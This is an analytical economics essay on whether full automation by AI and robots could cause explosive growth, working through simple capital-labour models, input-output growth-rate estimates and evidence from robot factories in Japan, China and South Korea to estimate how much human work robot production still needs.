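After five years the economy makes 32 times as many goods, but GDP has risen by only 41% and has almost stopped growing. Former factory workers could move into services and raise GDP further, but that too would happen only once. Physical output could thus grow explosively for years while GDP grew at an ordinary pace. GDP figures could therefore miss important changes, such as an army having 32 times as many drones.

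This weakens some of the best-known examples of weak links. Jones and Tonetti expect people to go on doing some tasks for decades, such as calming a confused patient with dementia, teaching a kindergarten class, playing professional sport and rewiring a renovated building. The first three could hold back GDP, but they aren't needed to build a robot factory, whereas electricians are.

In *We Won't Be Missed*, a 2025 paper on growth after AI can do all valuable work, the economist Pascual Restrepo similarly separates bottleneck work, which the economy needs to keep growing, from work it could leave to people without slowing down. As computing power expands, machines take over all the bottleneck work, and growth then depends on how fast computing power increases. But this result assumes that machines can do every task, given enough computing. In a 2025 extension of his model, some physical tasks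 stay unautomated. If those tasks are bottlenecks, extra computing power eventually stops helping, and the number of people who can do them limits growth again.

Suppose that installing and repairing machines still needs people, and that it takes one twentieth of the labour in physical production. If that production doubled every year, as Binder expects under full automation, it would grow twentyfold in a little over four years, and every available worker would then be installing or repairing machines. Binder thinks that people will probably have worked out how to automate the last tasks by then. At the rate American firms have automated since 1950, however, more than nine tenths of those tasks would still need people.

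## What machines would need in order to multiply without more workers

The task model shows how much more an economy can produce when machines take over part of the work. We can use a simpler model, with only machines and workers, to see how fast the machines themselves could multiply.

### When workers are the limit

Suppose that one kind of machine can make everything, including more machines, but needs people to run it. Yearly output, Y, is then the smaller of what the machines can support and what the workers can support:

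Y = min(a × K, b × L)

K is the value of the machines, and a is the yearly output that each dollar of them can support. L is the number of workers, and b is the output that each worker can support. If owners reinvest a share s of output, and a share δ of the machines wears out every year, then

machines next year = K + s × Y − δ × K

Forethought's figures for American manufacturing give a realistic value for a. The sector produces about $2.6 trillion of value a year with $5.4 trillion of capital, or $0.48 for each dollar of capital. (The note gives both figures in billions, an obvious error.) Its workers, about 13 million of them, produce roughly $200,000 each. A reasonable round number for wear is 8% a year, which is between the usual rates for buildings and equipment.

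A town with 1,000 such workers can produce $200 million a year. It needs $417 million of machines to do so, and any more would sit idle. The table shows the level at which the stock of machines settles for different rates of reinvestment.

| Share of output reinvested | Machines the town ends up with | Machines in use | Yearly output |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sixth | $417 million | $417 million | $200 million |
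| 20% | $500 million | $417 million | $200 million |
| 40% | $1,000 million | $417 million | $200 million |
| 100% | $2,500 million | $417 million | $200 million |

In every row, growth stops once machines wear out as fast as the owners buy them. The town in the last row has six times as many machines per worker as the town in the first, but the same output.

In practice, owners don't buy machines that nobody can run. They reinvest about enough to replace what wears out and equip any new workers. This fits the American economy, where people consume about four fifths of output and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment, according to Binder.

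Output can still grow in this model if output per worker (b) rises, for example because machines take over some of each worker's tasks. Owners then buy more machines to match. Machines and output can rise together for decades, but their growth is limited by growth in output per worker and in the number of workers.

### When machines no longer need workers

If the machines can run, repair and build themselves, the number of workers drops out of the formula. Output is a × K, and both the machines and their output grow at the rate

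g = s × a − δ

If owners reinvest everything, including the part of output that now pays wages, the self-expansion rate is 0.48 − 0.08, or 40% a year, and the number of machines doubles in about two years. If they reinvest 20%, the rate is 0.096 − 0.08, or 1.6% a year, and doubling takes about 44 years.

| Long-run growth | 20% reinvested | Everything reinvested |
|---|---|---|
| Machines need workers, whose number is fixed | 0% | 0% |
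| Machines need no workers | 1.6% | 40% |

So explosive growth in this model requires that machines stop needing workers and that owners reinvest most of what the machines produce. On these figures, owners would have to reinvest 79% of output for growth to reach 30% a year. With China's present investment of about 40% of GDP, growth would be 11% a year, and with South Korea's 30% it would be 6%.

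South Korea and China both grew at about this pace when their factories could draw on millions of farm workers. A country with more willing workers than machines is temporarily in the same position as one whose machines run themselves, because there is someone to operate every new machine. If 35% to 40% of output is reinvested, the formula gives growth of 9% to 11%, close to what both countries achieved in those decades. The match is partly luck, since the value of *a* comes from American factories and both countries were also adopting better techniques. But it suggests that removing the labour limit does not produce explosive growth at ordinary rates of investment.

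As the Foundation for American Innovation notes in *The limits to explosive growth*, the forecasts by Davidson and by Erdil and Besiroglu draw on what economists call the AK model, which assumes that more capital never brings diminishing returns. That assumption is plainly wrong while machines need people to run them. It is easier to defend for an economy that can manufacture its own workforce, where twice as many mines, factories and robots should produce about twice as much. Things like land, ore and sunlight are exceptions because nobody can manufacture them.

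### Closure

The self-expansion formula applies only if machines supply every input to new machines. Closure is the share of those inputs, across the whole supply chain, that machines supply without human work.

Suppose that making a robot takes 100 hours of work: 10 in the final assembly plant, 30 in the plants that make motors, gears and circuit boards, and 60 at steelworks, mines, power stations and building sites. If the assembly plant then runs without any employees, closure, the share of the work done without people, is 10%. Moving the other 90 hours abroad would remove them from the country's employment figures but wouldn't raise closure.

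Closure below 100% can still allow a burst of growth. If freed workers move to the remaining jobs, as Binder expects, closure of c lets output grow by a factor of 1/(1−c). Machines can then multiply at the self-expansion rate until they need every available worker again. The table shows how long this takes at a self-expansion rate of 40% a year if closure jumps from zero to the level shown.

| Closure | Output can multiply by | Years until workers are the limit again |
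|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 10 | 7 |
| 99% | 100 | 14 |
| 100% | no limit from labour | never |

In practice, closure rises gradually. If it rises by one percentage point a year, the limit on output goes up by 2% when closure moves from 50% to 51%, by 11% from 90% to 91%, and by 100% from 98% to 99%. An economy could therefore grow at an ordinary rate for decades and then speed up abruptly, even if the pace of automation never changed. But the last tasks may also be the hardest to automate. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining work each year, as Jones and Tonetti assume in their account of steady growth, closure rises more and more slowly and growth does not speed up.

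### From one machine to many industries

No real machine makes everything. Manufacturers also need ore, electricity and factory buildings from other industries, which themselves need machines.

Suppose an economy consists only of mines and machine shops. Each $1 of new machines contains $0.40 of metal. The shops need $1 of installed machines to produce $1 of machines a year, and the mines need $2 of installed machines to produce $1 of metal a year. A tenth of all machines wears out every year.

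If mining metal took no machines, the shops could grow by 90% a year, because each dollar of machines produces another dollar of machines a year and loses ten cents to wear. But mining the metal takes another 80 cents of machines, so the economy needs $1.80 of machines to produce each dollar of new ones a year. Of that dollar, 18 cents replaces worn-out machines and 82 cents is left for expansion. The economy therefore grows by 0.82 ÷ 1.80, or 46% a year, about half as fast. To sustain this rate, it must keep 44% of its machines in the mines and 56% in the shops. If too many are in the shops, some will run out of metal.

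This fastest steady rate is called the von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out how to compute it. An economy would grow at this rate if all net output went into new capital in the best proportions.

For a real economy, the data come from input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. One entry might be the electricity used to make a dollar of aluminium. The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s. According to Binder, he used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. The most recent detailed American tables cover 2017. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment each industry holds.

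With many industries, the calculation uses matrices, which are grids of numbers with a row and a column for each industry:

x = A x + D x + g B x

Here x lists how much each industry produces in a year. The term Ax is the material industries use up, Dx is the equipment that replaces what has worn out, and gBx is the new equipment every industry needs to grow at rate g. Together these use up all output, leaving nothing for households.

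Most lists of outputs don't satisfy this equation, because they give too much of one product and too little of another. If a list x satisfies it at some rate g, mathematicians call g an eigenvalue and x an eigenvector. The von Neumann growth rate is the eigenvalue whose list has a positive output for every industry. With only one industry, this rate is a − δ, the self-expansion rate with full reinvestment.

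### Binder's estimates for the United States

Binder made this calculation for 398 American industries in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He assumes machines do all the work but production methods otherwise stay as in 2017. With free labour and plants keeping their current hours, the economy could grow at a continuously compounded rate of 0.61 a year, which would increase output by 84% in one year and double it in 1.1 years. This is faster than the 40% from the simple model, at least partly because Binder's economy concentrates on the industries that build capital. Machinery, for example, would rise from 1% of output to 17%.

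Machine labour costs money, so Binder adds one industry that makes robots and another that runs data centres. He assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and, by working almost around the clock, replaces about four full-time workers. A server, with its share of the data centre, costs $425,000 and replaces about 130 workers. Paying for both lowers the rate to 0.56. The table shows this and further deductions, each added to the ones above it.

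| Growth rate per year | Present hours | Emergency hours | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing priced in | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Construction and delivery lags | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Part of output consumed | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

Emergency hours are the hours plants could run in a war, day and night with pauses for maintenance. Binder expects a robot economy to run somewhere between emergency hours and every hour of the week. Many plants now stop at night because their workers go home, so the difference between the columns is a real-world counterpart to the idle machines in the simple model. At emergency hours, after allowing for everything except consumption, the growth rate is 0.59, and output doubles in 1.2 years.

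Growth is more sensitive to robot and computing costs than the small drop from 0.61 to 0.56 suggests, and those costs are uncertain. In Binder's tables, a tenfold increase in them lowers the growth rate at present hours from 0.56 to 0.33 and lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 to 2.1 years, although his later essay says that such an increase would not affect growth significantly. A robot body could plausibly cost ten times the assumed $30,000, because humanoid robots currently cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. The computing estimate depends on how much processing it takes to match a human brain, and plausible figures for that span a factor of 10,000. With a tenfold increase in costs, growth would still be very fast by historical standards.

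### South Korea, China and other countries

Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, using coarser tables with 45 industries, but South Korea was not among them. He found no reliable data for China, though he expects its rate to be somewhat higher than the American one because its production relies more on labour.

On the coarser tables, the potential growth rate is 0.54 for the United States, 0.50 for Japan and 0.39 for Germany. The average is also 0.54, excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, which Binder leaves out because their data are distorted. Of these three countries, Germany has the highest robot density and the lowest rate, while the United States has the lowest density and the highest rate. Three countries are too few to establish a pattern, and some of the variation is probably noise. France's rate is 0.68, for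 instance, and its production methods are unlikely to differ that much from Germany's.

However, heavy automation might go with slower potential growth, because a firm that replaces workers with equipment often uses more capital for each unit of output, which lowers a. If a factory needs twice as much capital to produce the same goods, a falls from 0.48 to 0.24, and the self-expansion rate with full reinvestment falls from 40% to 16%. Saving labour makes sense while labour is expensive, but once machines can do all the work, a factory designed around cheap labour might multiply faster.

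### Forethought's estimates

Forethought also estimates about a year, using cruder methods. One compares output with capital in American manufacturing. At $2.6 trillion a year, the sector takes about two years to produce goods worth as much as its own capital, and longer working hours would shorten that. The estimates are for a hypothetical case in which humanoid robots copy themselves without human help and must build their factories from scratch.

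The note's estimates of the first doubling time differ somewhat, from "on the order of a year" in the main text to "a few years" at the end of the appendix. Forethought thinks the real figure could be at the shorter end, because people would help at first and existing factories could switch to making robots. It adds that the numbers of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have at times doubled about every two years. These precedents show that industry can expand quickly when demand is strong, but they are weak evidence about self-expansion, because people did much of the work and buyers outside those industries paid for it.

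The agreement between Forethought and Binder is weaker confirmation than it looks because both rely on American statistics that compare output with the capital used to produce it. An error in how statisticians value capital would affect both.

Unlike Binder's calculation, Forethought's also allows robots to become cheaper with experience. Forethought expects the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. In a study it cites, the figure for the economy as a whole is three. At that rate, if the first three doublings took a year each, the next three would take six months each and the three after that would take three months each. The number of robots would then multiply by 512 in a little over five years.

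Forethought extends this to the largest robot population that the Earth could power. If each robot used as much energy as a human body, 5% of the sunlight reaching the planet could run 100 trillion of them. Forethought's middle estimate is that the population would by then double every few hours, with a range from a few days to less than a second. The fastest result is absurd for any physical factory, which shows how unreliable such a long extrapolation is. Fruit fly populations can double in days, and this comparison is somewhat more informative because it shows that physics allows complex things to copy themselves that fast, though not that anyone could build a factory that does so. Forethought also concedes that buildings or infrastructure may improve more slowly than robots and limit overall growth.

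### Buildings, machine tools and chips

Binder calculates that a robot that costs $30,000 and does $260,000 of work a year pays for itself in about six weeks. This doesn't show that robots could double every six weeks, because a robot produces nothing without a machine tool, a building and a power supply. American manufacturing has about $420,000 of capital per worker, so the robot is only a small part of the cost of equipping a workplace.

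*Robotic versus traditional capital complementarity and economic growth* (Bucci, Prettner and Saadaoui, 2025) models this limit in a fully automated economy. Output comes from "robotic capital", such as robots and AI, and "traditional capital", such as assembly lines and other machines. Growth depends on how easily one can replace the other, how quickly capital wears out and how strongly people prefer to consume now rather than later. If the two are poor substitutes, investing only in robots soon adds little output, just as buying more machines adds little today when there are no workers to run them.

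Traditional capital limits how fast an automated economy can grow but doesn't stop its growth, because such an economy can manufacture more of it, whereas today's economy cannot manufacture workers. Bucci and colleagues find that full automation can be consistent with optimists' expectations, depending on these conditions. Judging by Binder's tables for the United States, even completely free robots and computers would raise the growth rate only from 0.56 to 0.61, because almost all the capital that has to multiply is traditional.

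Chip making is a harder case because robots need chips to control them, and chip plants are among the most complex factories in the world, with equipment that can take years to order and install. Binder doubts that chips would hold back growth for long. They make up a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, so it could afford to spend far more on them. In the fastest-growing economy he considers, data centres account for only 0.5% of output and electronics for 6.4%.

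A small share of output does not fully answer this objection, since a cheap part can stop production if nobody can make more of it. Input-output tables also average over everything within an industry, so they cannot show whether one type of lithography machine, which prints the patterns on chips, is much harder to multiply than the industry's other machinery. The calculation also treats the United States as a closed economy, although the most advanced of these machines come from a single Dutch company, ASML. Less advanced chips would be easier to make in large numbers, and if they were good enough to run robots, the bottleneck would matter much less.

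### Construction time, ore and energy

Machines cannot help make more machines until the buildings that house them are finished. If an economy doubles every year, it will be four times as large by the time a factory that takes two years to build can open. Binder accounts for this delay by treating waiting time as a cost that rises with the growth rate. At emergency hours, with the cost of robots and computing included, the growth rate is 0.79 if new capital starts work at once, 0.68 if buildings wait half a year on average, and 0.49 if they wait two years.

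Materials sit unused for an average of only about half the construction time, because some arrive near the end. Most factories take one to two years to build, so the average wait is six months to a year. Tesla built its Shanghai car plant in 168 days. On these figures, ordinary construction times slow growth but leave it far above 30% a year. Binder's case is strong here, though power stations and chip plants can take longer to build, and permit delays could last longer than construction.

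Copper is the metal of most concern. People have mined about 800 million tonnes of it, and nearly all is still in use, so doubling the world's capital stock would mean mining about as much again. The copper content of ore would fall from roughly 0.5% today to 0.37%. In an economy ten times as large, it would be around 0.15%, and mining would need more than three times as much equipment per tonne of copper. Aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses, though the parts have to be larger. Binder estimates that poorer ores of all kinds would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02.

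Oil is a tighter constraint, because building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. Replacing all fossil fuels would lower the rate at emergency hours from 0.79 to 0.50 with nuclear power, or to 0.45 with solar panels and batteries. These figures do not account for construction time.

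### Consumption and the decision to reinvest

The von Neumann rate assumes that households consume nothing, which no government or public would accept for long. Binder estimates a more realistic rate with the Ramsey model, a standard model of how a planner would divide output between consumption and investment. Allowing for consumption in this way lowers the growth rate at emergency hours from 0.59 to 0.32, or 38% a year. At present hours the rate is 0.23, or 26% a year, which is just below the threshold for explosive growth. Consumption alone can therefore determine whether a fully automated economy counts as explosive.

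The Ramsey planner still reinvests at least about half of output, because returns are so high. It is uncertain whether real owners would do the same. In an interview with Forethought, Binder argues that competition makes it hard to keep reinvesting less than rivals do. If two countries start equal and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half, the first produces about twice as much after two years. That would frighten the slower-growing country, especially if the output included weapons. But competition between firms can also reduce reinvestment, as in China, where price wars have cut the profits that would pay for new factories and equipment.

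Owners also need a reason to want so many goods. Bringing everyone to the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, according to Binder. That leaves room for at least three doublings. After that, growth would depend more on new kinds of consumption, or on governments and companies that want industrial capacity for its own sake.

The person who posted the interview *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026) to the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little information about how likely it is. This is fair, because the input-output calculation assumes full automation and cannot estimate the chance of reaching it. The calculation mainly shows that, once machines no longer need workers, today's production methods are good enough for very fast growth if owners reinvest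 most of the output.

### The same factories in a slow or a fast economy

Suppose the town with 1,000 workers and $500 million of machines obtains software that can run all its machines without people. Output rises at once from $200 million to $240 million because the idle machines start up. After that, output grows by 1.6% a year if the owners still reinvest 20% of it, and by 40% a year if they reinvest all of it. Yet the software doesn't immediately change the number of machines in the town's factories, or the number of machines per worker if the owners keep their workers on the payroll.

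Robot density would therefore not reflect the change that matters most in this model. A rise in density could also be mistaken for a sign of growth. If the owners had bought another $500 million of machines before the software arrived, density would have doubled while output stayed at $200 million.

A better test than robot density would be whether South Korean or Chinese factories could double their production of machines without hiring anyone, and without their domestic or foreign suppliers hiring anyone either.

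## How much human work it still takes to make and install a robot

An industrial arm costs about $31,000 on average, based on IFR sales figures, and its buyer typically spends about twice that amount putting it to work. Reports of robots building robots mostly concern the arm's final assembly, which is a small part of the total cost. Whether robots could multiply without more workers also depends on the work before and after assembly, from mining the metal to repairing the finished robot.

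### From raw metal to a finished arm

An industrial arm is a series of metal castings connected by joints. Each joint has a servo motor, which can stop at an exact angle, and a drive that regulates the motor's current. It also has a reducer, a set of gears that turns the motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement. A controller in a separate cabinet coordinates the joints, and people program it with a handheld device called a teach pendant.

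Interact Analysis' *35% of the Value of Industrial Robots Comes from Servo Motors* (2023) compares worldwide sales of these parts in 2022 with sales of whole robots. The last column of the table uses IFR's assumption that the robot is a third of the cost of an installed system.

| Part of the cost | Share of the robot's price | Share of the installed system |
|---|---|---|
| Reducers | 14% | 5% |
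| Servo motors | 11% | 4% |
| Servo drives | 10% | 3% |
| Controller | 8% | 3% |
| Teach pendant and extra position sensors | 5% | 2% |
| Body, cables, research, sales, profit and other costs | 52% | 17% |
| Grippers, safety equipment, installation, programming | | 67% |

Reducers account for 9% of the price of small jointed arms, but 20% for larger ones, which need several expensive gearboxes.

FANUC's *Introduction of Factories* describes most of these steps plant by plant. FANUC, a Japanese company, has made more industrial robots than any other manufacturer and also makes many of their parts. It sells automation, so it has a reason to stress its robots' work over that of its employees.

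The metal comes from outside FANUC, from mines, smelters and steelworks that people run with large machines. Every row of the table includes some of these workers' wages. In FANUC's casting plant, robots cast motor parts, unload them, bend them and remove rough edges. Machine tools then cut parts to exact dimensions. FANUC's *Tsukuba Machining Factory* describes the company's largest machining plant, which opened in 2018, as automated "from input to output". Robots pick raw pieces out of bins, driverless carts take them from one process to the next, and a conveyor carries the finished parts to the robot factory next door.

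FANUC says its machining plants can run unmanned for long hours, including nights and weekends. This suggests that people are there at other times, probably to prepare jobs, replace worn tools and fix faults.

Robots also do much of the assembling, testing and packing of servo motors, and they do every step in making the drives, from mounting circuit boards to the final test. They paint the arm's parts and help make the controller's steel cabinet.

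FANUC lists no plant for reducers. A few specialised firms account for over 75% of world reducer sales, according to a Chinese competitor quoted by Asian Robotics Review. The number of people these firms need to make each reducer is one of the larger unknowns in the supply chain.

In its description of its robot factory, FANUC does not say how much of the assembly people do. The description starts with the finished arm, which machines carry to a test area and run continuously before inspection. FANUC gives more detail about its machine tools. Robots assemble the tool changers on their own, but workers and robots assemble the spindles together.

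Robots have helped make robot parts for more than forty years without causing explosive growth. *Fanuc combines machining and assembly in FMS* (1983) describes a factory that already relied mainly on robots to load machine tools and assemble servo motors.

### Installation, programming and repair

A new robot arm comes without a gripper or a program. Specialist firms called integrators design the work area, choose or build the gripper, connect the robot to the other machines, program its movements and check that it cannot injure anyone. Machines help with design and simulation, but people do most of this work, and much of it differs for every customer.

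Based on IFR's sales totals, integration costs about twice as much as the robot. The ratio is lower for collaborative robots, which are light arms designed to work close to people. MfgRobots' *2026 Cobot Cost Guide* lists the arm at $25,000 to $60,000 and the complete system at $40,000 to $150,000, or about 1.6 to 2.5 times the price of the arm. A trade website's price guide is weaker evidence than IFR's totals, but it also suggests that integration can cost more than the robot.

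IFR reports that simpler programming and system integration are lowering the cost of deploying robots. AI could do much of the remaining programming, but someone would still have to bolt the robot to the floor, lay the cables and test the safety equipment.

Once installed, robots need servicing for as long as they work. UBTech, a Chinese maker of humanoid robots, says its Walker S2 can change its own battery in about three minutes. A worker no longer has to do that, but the robot still needs maintenance and repair (Mixnews, *Роботы делают роботов*, 2026).

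### Factories where robots build robots

FANUC was making around 8,000 robots a month when it finished its 750,000th, and had capacity for 11,000, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *FANUC produces 750,000th robot*. Modern Machine Shop's *FANUC Announces Production Of 750,000th Robot* repeats the claim that FANUC's factories are fully automated, which is hard to reconcile with the workers mentioned in the company's own account. Anderson (2014) reported from a visit, in *More Robots = More Jobs*, that more than 2,700 robots were working in the company's 20 factories near Mount Fuji.

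The Swiss-Swedish company ABB opened a $150 million robot factory in Shanghai in December 2022. Its planned capacity is more than 100,000 robots a year, according to Ng in *Zurich-based robotics giant ABB expects Chinese electric vehicle makers and SME sector*. ABB calls the plant "fully automated", but also says that people there work alongside robots and share tasks with them. The robots drive screws, assemble parts and move materials.

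At the opening of ABB's Shanghai robotics factory, the company's robotics president said that more automation and a more advanced process had raised capacity by 300% and halved the space needed, according to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Commerce's *ABB unit unveils 'new era of automation'* (2022). The 300% figure refers to capacity, not output or hours of work. The closest figure for staff covers ABB's robotics businesses in China, which employed more than 2,000 engineers, technology experts and managers at 20 locations when ABB announced its investment in the factory (Autocar Professional's *ABB to invest $150 million in Shanghai for advanced robotics factory*).

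KUKA, a German robot maker owned by the Chinese appliance company Midea, started a production line for heavy robots in Foshan in January 2023. Qiu (2023), in *Robots make robots in Guangdong*, reports that the 35-metre line has 12 robots and six driverless carts and cost about 20 million yuan ($2.94 million). Chen Feng, KUKA's director of operations in China, said that the workers there are "only assistants".

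In *Robots Build Robots at Kuka's Guangdong Facility, Producing One Every Half Hour*, Wang (2025) reports that pace from a visit. At that rate, 12 robots would build another 12 in six hours, which would be an absurdly fast doubling time. The speed of the assembly line is misleading because the line receives finished motors, reducers, castings and controllers, and adds only the last few steps.

Automating the line did not transform its output either. According to Chen, it makes 50% more per shift than a human workforce and over 30% more per hour. The two figures are consistent if the line also runs about 15% longer in each shift.

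The whole Foshan plant makes about 30,000 robots a year. In 2018 KUKA announced a robot park in the same district with capacity for 75,000 by 2024. FANUC's plants were also running at less than three quarters of capacity. Such plants cost little to build and equip compared with the value of the robots they can make. ABB's cost $150 million, while 100,000 robots a year at the average price would sell for about $3 billion. If orders had been plentiful, these companies could have made many more robots without new technology.

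The humanoid robot maker UBTech opened a plant in Liuzhou, in southern China, on 12 September 2026, with a planned capacity of 10,000 robots a year, or one every ten minutes. The company describes the plant as "robots building robots", according to 曹 (2026), *Weltweit erste intelligente Fabrik für humanoide Roboter nimmt die Produktion auf*. UBTech's own robots stack and unstack goods, load machines and carry materials. Final assembly uses collaborative arms, rotating tables and power-assisted manipulators, which usually help a person lift and position heavy parts.

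Outside reports are more cautious. According to Sözcü's *İnsansı robotlar kendi fabrikalarını kurdu*, special-purpose machines, robot arms and human workers still do much of the precise assembly. Mixnews reports that UBTech has not disclosed what share of the work its robots do, and that the plant has not yet shown it can reach its planned output. The plant also appears to be planned around ordinary working hours, since making 10,000 robots a year at the planned rate of one every ten minutes would take 1,667 hours, or about 32 hours a week. A plant that needed no workers could run about five times as long if it had enough parts and customers.

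Another Chinese company, Leju, has a line that makes one humanoid every 30 minutes, or about 10,000 a year, with 24 assembly stages and 77 inspection steps (Fox News' *Humanoid robots hit mass production in China*). Leju says its output is more than 50% higher than with older methods, a useful productivity gain and about the same as KUKA claimed for its line.

FANUC, ABB, KUKA and UBTech do not say how many people work in these plants, so readers cannot tell from the companies' descriptions how much human work remains.

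### Where China's new robots went and who made them

In China, electronics makers installed 96,400 robots in 2025, car makers 78,900, and metal and machinery firms 78,700, according to IFR. Most of these robots make phones, cars, batteries and other products, rather than machines that can make things. The metal and machinery group, which includes robot and machine-tool builders among many others, accounted for 22% of the year's installations.

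A rough estimate based on FANUC's figures suggests that only a small share of China's new robots were used to make more robots. FANUC had 2,700 robots at work in 2014. If that number had doubled to 5,400 by the time it was making 96,000 robots a year, it had one robot at work for every 18 it made annually. At that ratio, China would need about 20,000 robots to make all 354,000 that it installed in 2025. Expanding that group by 20% in a year would take 4,000 more, or about 1% of China's installations that year. Tripling this figure to allow for reducer makers and other machine-tool builders gives 12,000, or 3.4%.

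The estimate is crude and covers only robots and machine tools. A self-expanding economy would also need trucks, chips, power equipment and building materials, so some of the robots in those industries would count too. But the figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that most of China's new robots are enlarging the industry that makes robots.

Chinese companies make more of the robots sold in China than they used to. They sold 195,000 robots at home in 2025, or 55% of the market. In 2012 foreign makers held over 85%, according to Power Systems Design. The 55% excludes the many foreign-brand robots that are also made in China. ABB, for example, supplies over 90% of its Chinese sales from its Shanghai plant.

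Wang reports that KUKA's Foshan plant gets 80% to 90% of its parts from southern China. The rest, mainly some large reducers, may still come from abroad. Having suppliers nearby has cut the plant's production costs by about a third and delivery times from two or three months to two or three weeks. This makes it easier to expand production quickly, but nearby suppliers don't necessarily need fewer workers than distant ones.

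Chinese factories made 635,056 industrial robots in the first seven months of 2026, according to official figures reported in NDTV's *One Robot Every 10 Minutes* (2026). That is more than factories worldwide installed in all of 2025 by IFR's count, so the Chinese figures must include many machines that IFR leaves out.

South Korea is a much smaller producer. Its factories installed about 30,000 robots in 2025, roughly what KUKA's Foshan plant makes in a year. Korean robot makers have long bought reducers and servo motors from abroad, especially from Japan, but a reliable current figure is hard to find. If they imported all their reducers, motors and drives, 35% of the price of a Korean robot would go to foreign suppliers. In that case, even if South Korea automated all its robot plants, it would still need workers in Japan for each additional arm.

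### How fast people could expand robot production

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research organisation Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate how quickly robot production could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They assume that ordinary engineers, managers and factory workers run the expansion. They mostly leave out robots building robots, which they expect to matter later, once many capable robots are in use.

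| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 trend |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | about 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | about 2.7 years |

The robot arms that fill South Korean and Chinese factories have the slowest growth in the table. Humanoids have the fastest, but Denain and Rivière distrust that trend because it starts from a few hundred machines and most buyers want the robots for research or publicity.

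Production can grow much faster when demand surges, as it does in wartime. American production of fighter planes was growing 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War surge and 2.8-fold a year during it. Growth in Soviet tank production rose from 1.32-fold to 1.91-fold a year. In the cases Denain and Rivière consider most comparable, the yearly multiple rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. They conclude that output of established types of robot could double every 10 to 16 months. Applying the same factors to robot arms alone gives a doubling time of about 10 to 20 months, because their output was growing more slowly to begin with.

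People achieved the wartime rates by converting car factories and hiring workers, and production fell sharply once the demand ended. Robot output could therefore double every year for several years without robots replacing any of the workers who make them.

The first delay is building the factories. Denain and Rivière think a humanoid robot factory could open in six to nine months in China if funding were unlimited, but would take two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an existing American car plant takes six to ten months.

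Their staffing estimate is less convincing. They calculate that making ten million humanoids a year would require 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, with about 40,000 people to build them and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. But the American company Agility plans 500 staff for a plant of 70,000 square feet. At that density, the 110 million square feet in their calculation would need almost 800,000 people. Denain and Rivière point out that larger plants should need fewer people for each robot, but this effect would have to explain a more than sixfold gap from even their upper estimate.

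Reducers, a type of precision gearbox, are the parts that most limit humanoid production. Denain and Rivière assume each humanoid needs six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones. The world makes about three million planetary and two million cycloidal reducers a year, enough for only about 500,000 humanoids even if humanoid makers took them all. Industrial arms need many of the same parts. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to at least quadruple by 2030, and consider a 10- to 30-fold rise plausible if demand surges.

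If the surge began at the end of 2027, they think humanoid production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, or 5 to 10 million if reducer makers expanded aggressively. Even the lower range would be about a hundred times the output of 2025, and people would still be running the factories.

### A rough estimate of closure

The closure of an industrial arm is the share of its inputs that machines supply without human work. No one publishes this figure, but the cost shares above allow a rough estimate. The automation percentages in the next table are guesses. They are highest for parts such as motors and drives, where FANUC describes long stretches of automatic production, and lowest for integration. All of them allow for human work at suppliers, including mines.

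| Part of the installed system | Share of cost | Done without people, low guess | High guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reducers, motors, drives, controller and other main parts | 16% | 40% | 70% |
| Body, assembly, research, sales and the rest of the robot | 17% | 20% | 50% |
| Grippers, safety equipment, installation, programming | 67% | 5% | 20% |
| Whole system | 100% | 13% | 33% |

These guesses put closure at 13% to 33% for an installed robot and 30% to 60% for the arm alone. Weighting by cost probably understates how much physical work machines do, because automating a step makes it cheap.

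Another way to measure the remaining human work is to estimate the hours it takes. Workers receive about 58% of income in American business, by Jones and Tonetti's figures. If the same share of a $90,000 system goes to wages along the supply chain, that is about $52,000. At an average labour cost of $25 an hour, this pays for about 2,100 hours, or roughly one person working full-time for a year. The estimate falls to 1,300 hours at $40 an hour and rises to 5,200 at $10.

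Final assembly is a small part of this work. Agility's planned 500 staff would make 10,000 humanoids a year, which is about 100 hours of work each. A robot arm has far fewer joints and should take less. Fully automating final assembly would therefore remove 5% of the human work or less, and let the same workforce make about 5% more robots. If machines instead did all the work that the buyer pays for beyond the robot itself, the same workforce could supply about three times as many working systems, assuming those costs contain as much labour per dollar as the robot's price. After that, the number of workers would limit production again.

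Better data could change these numbers a lot. The most useful data would be the hours worked per robot at FANUC, ABB, KUKA and UBTech, and at the firms that make their reducers. Integrators could report how much of their revenue pays for engineers' time and how much for equipment. Interact Analysis' 52% for the rest of the robot combines metal, wages, research and profit, which need separating. South Korea's customs and industry statistics could show how much foreign work its robots contain. Repair records would also help, because if a robot needs 50 hours of a technician's time each year, repairs add 600 hours of work over a 12-year life.

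## Which indicators would tell a real onset from ordinary automation

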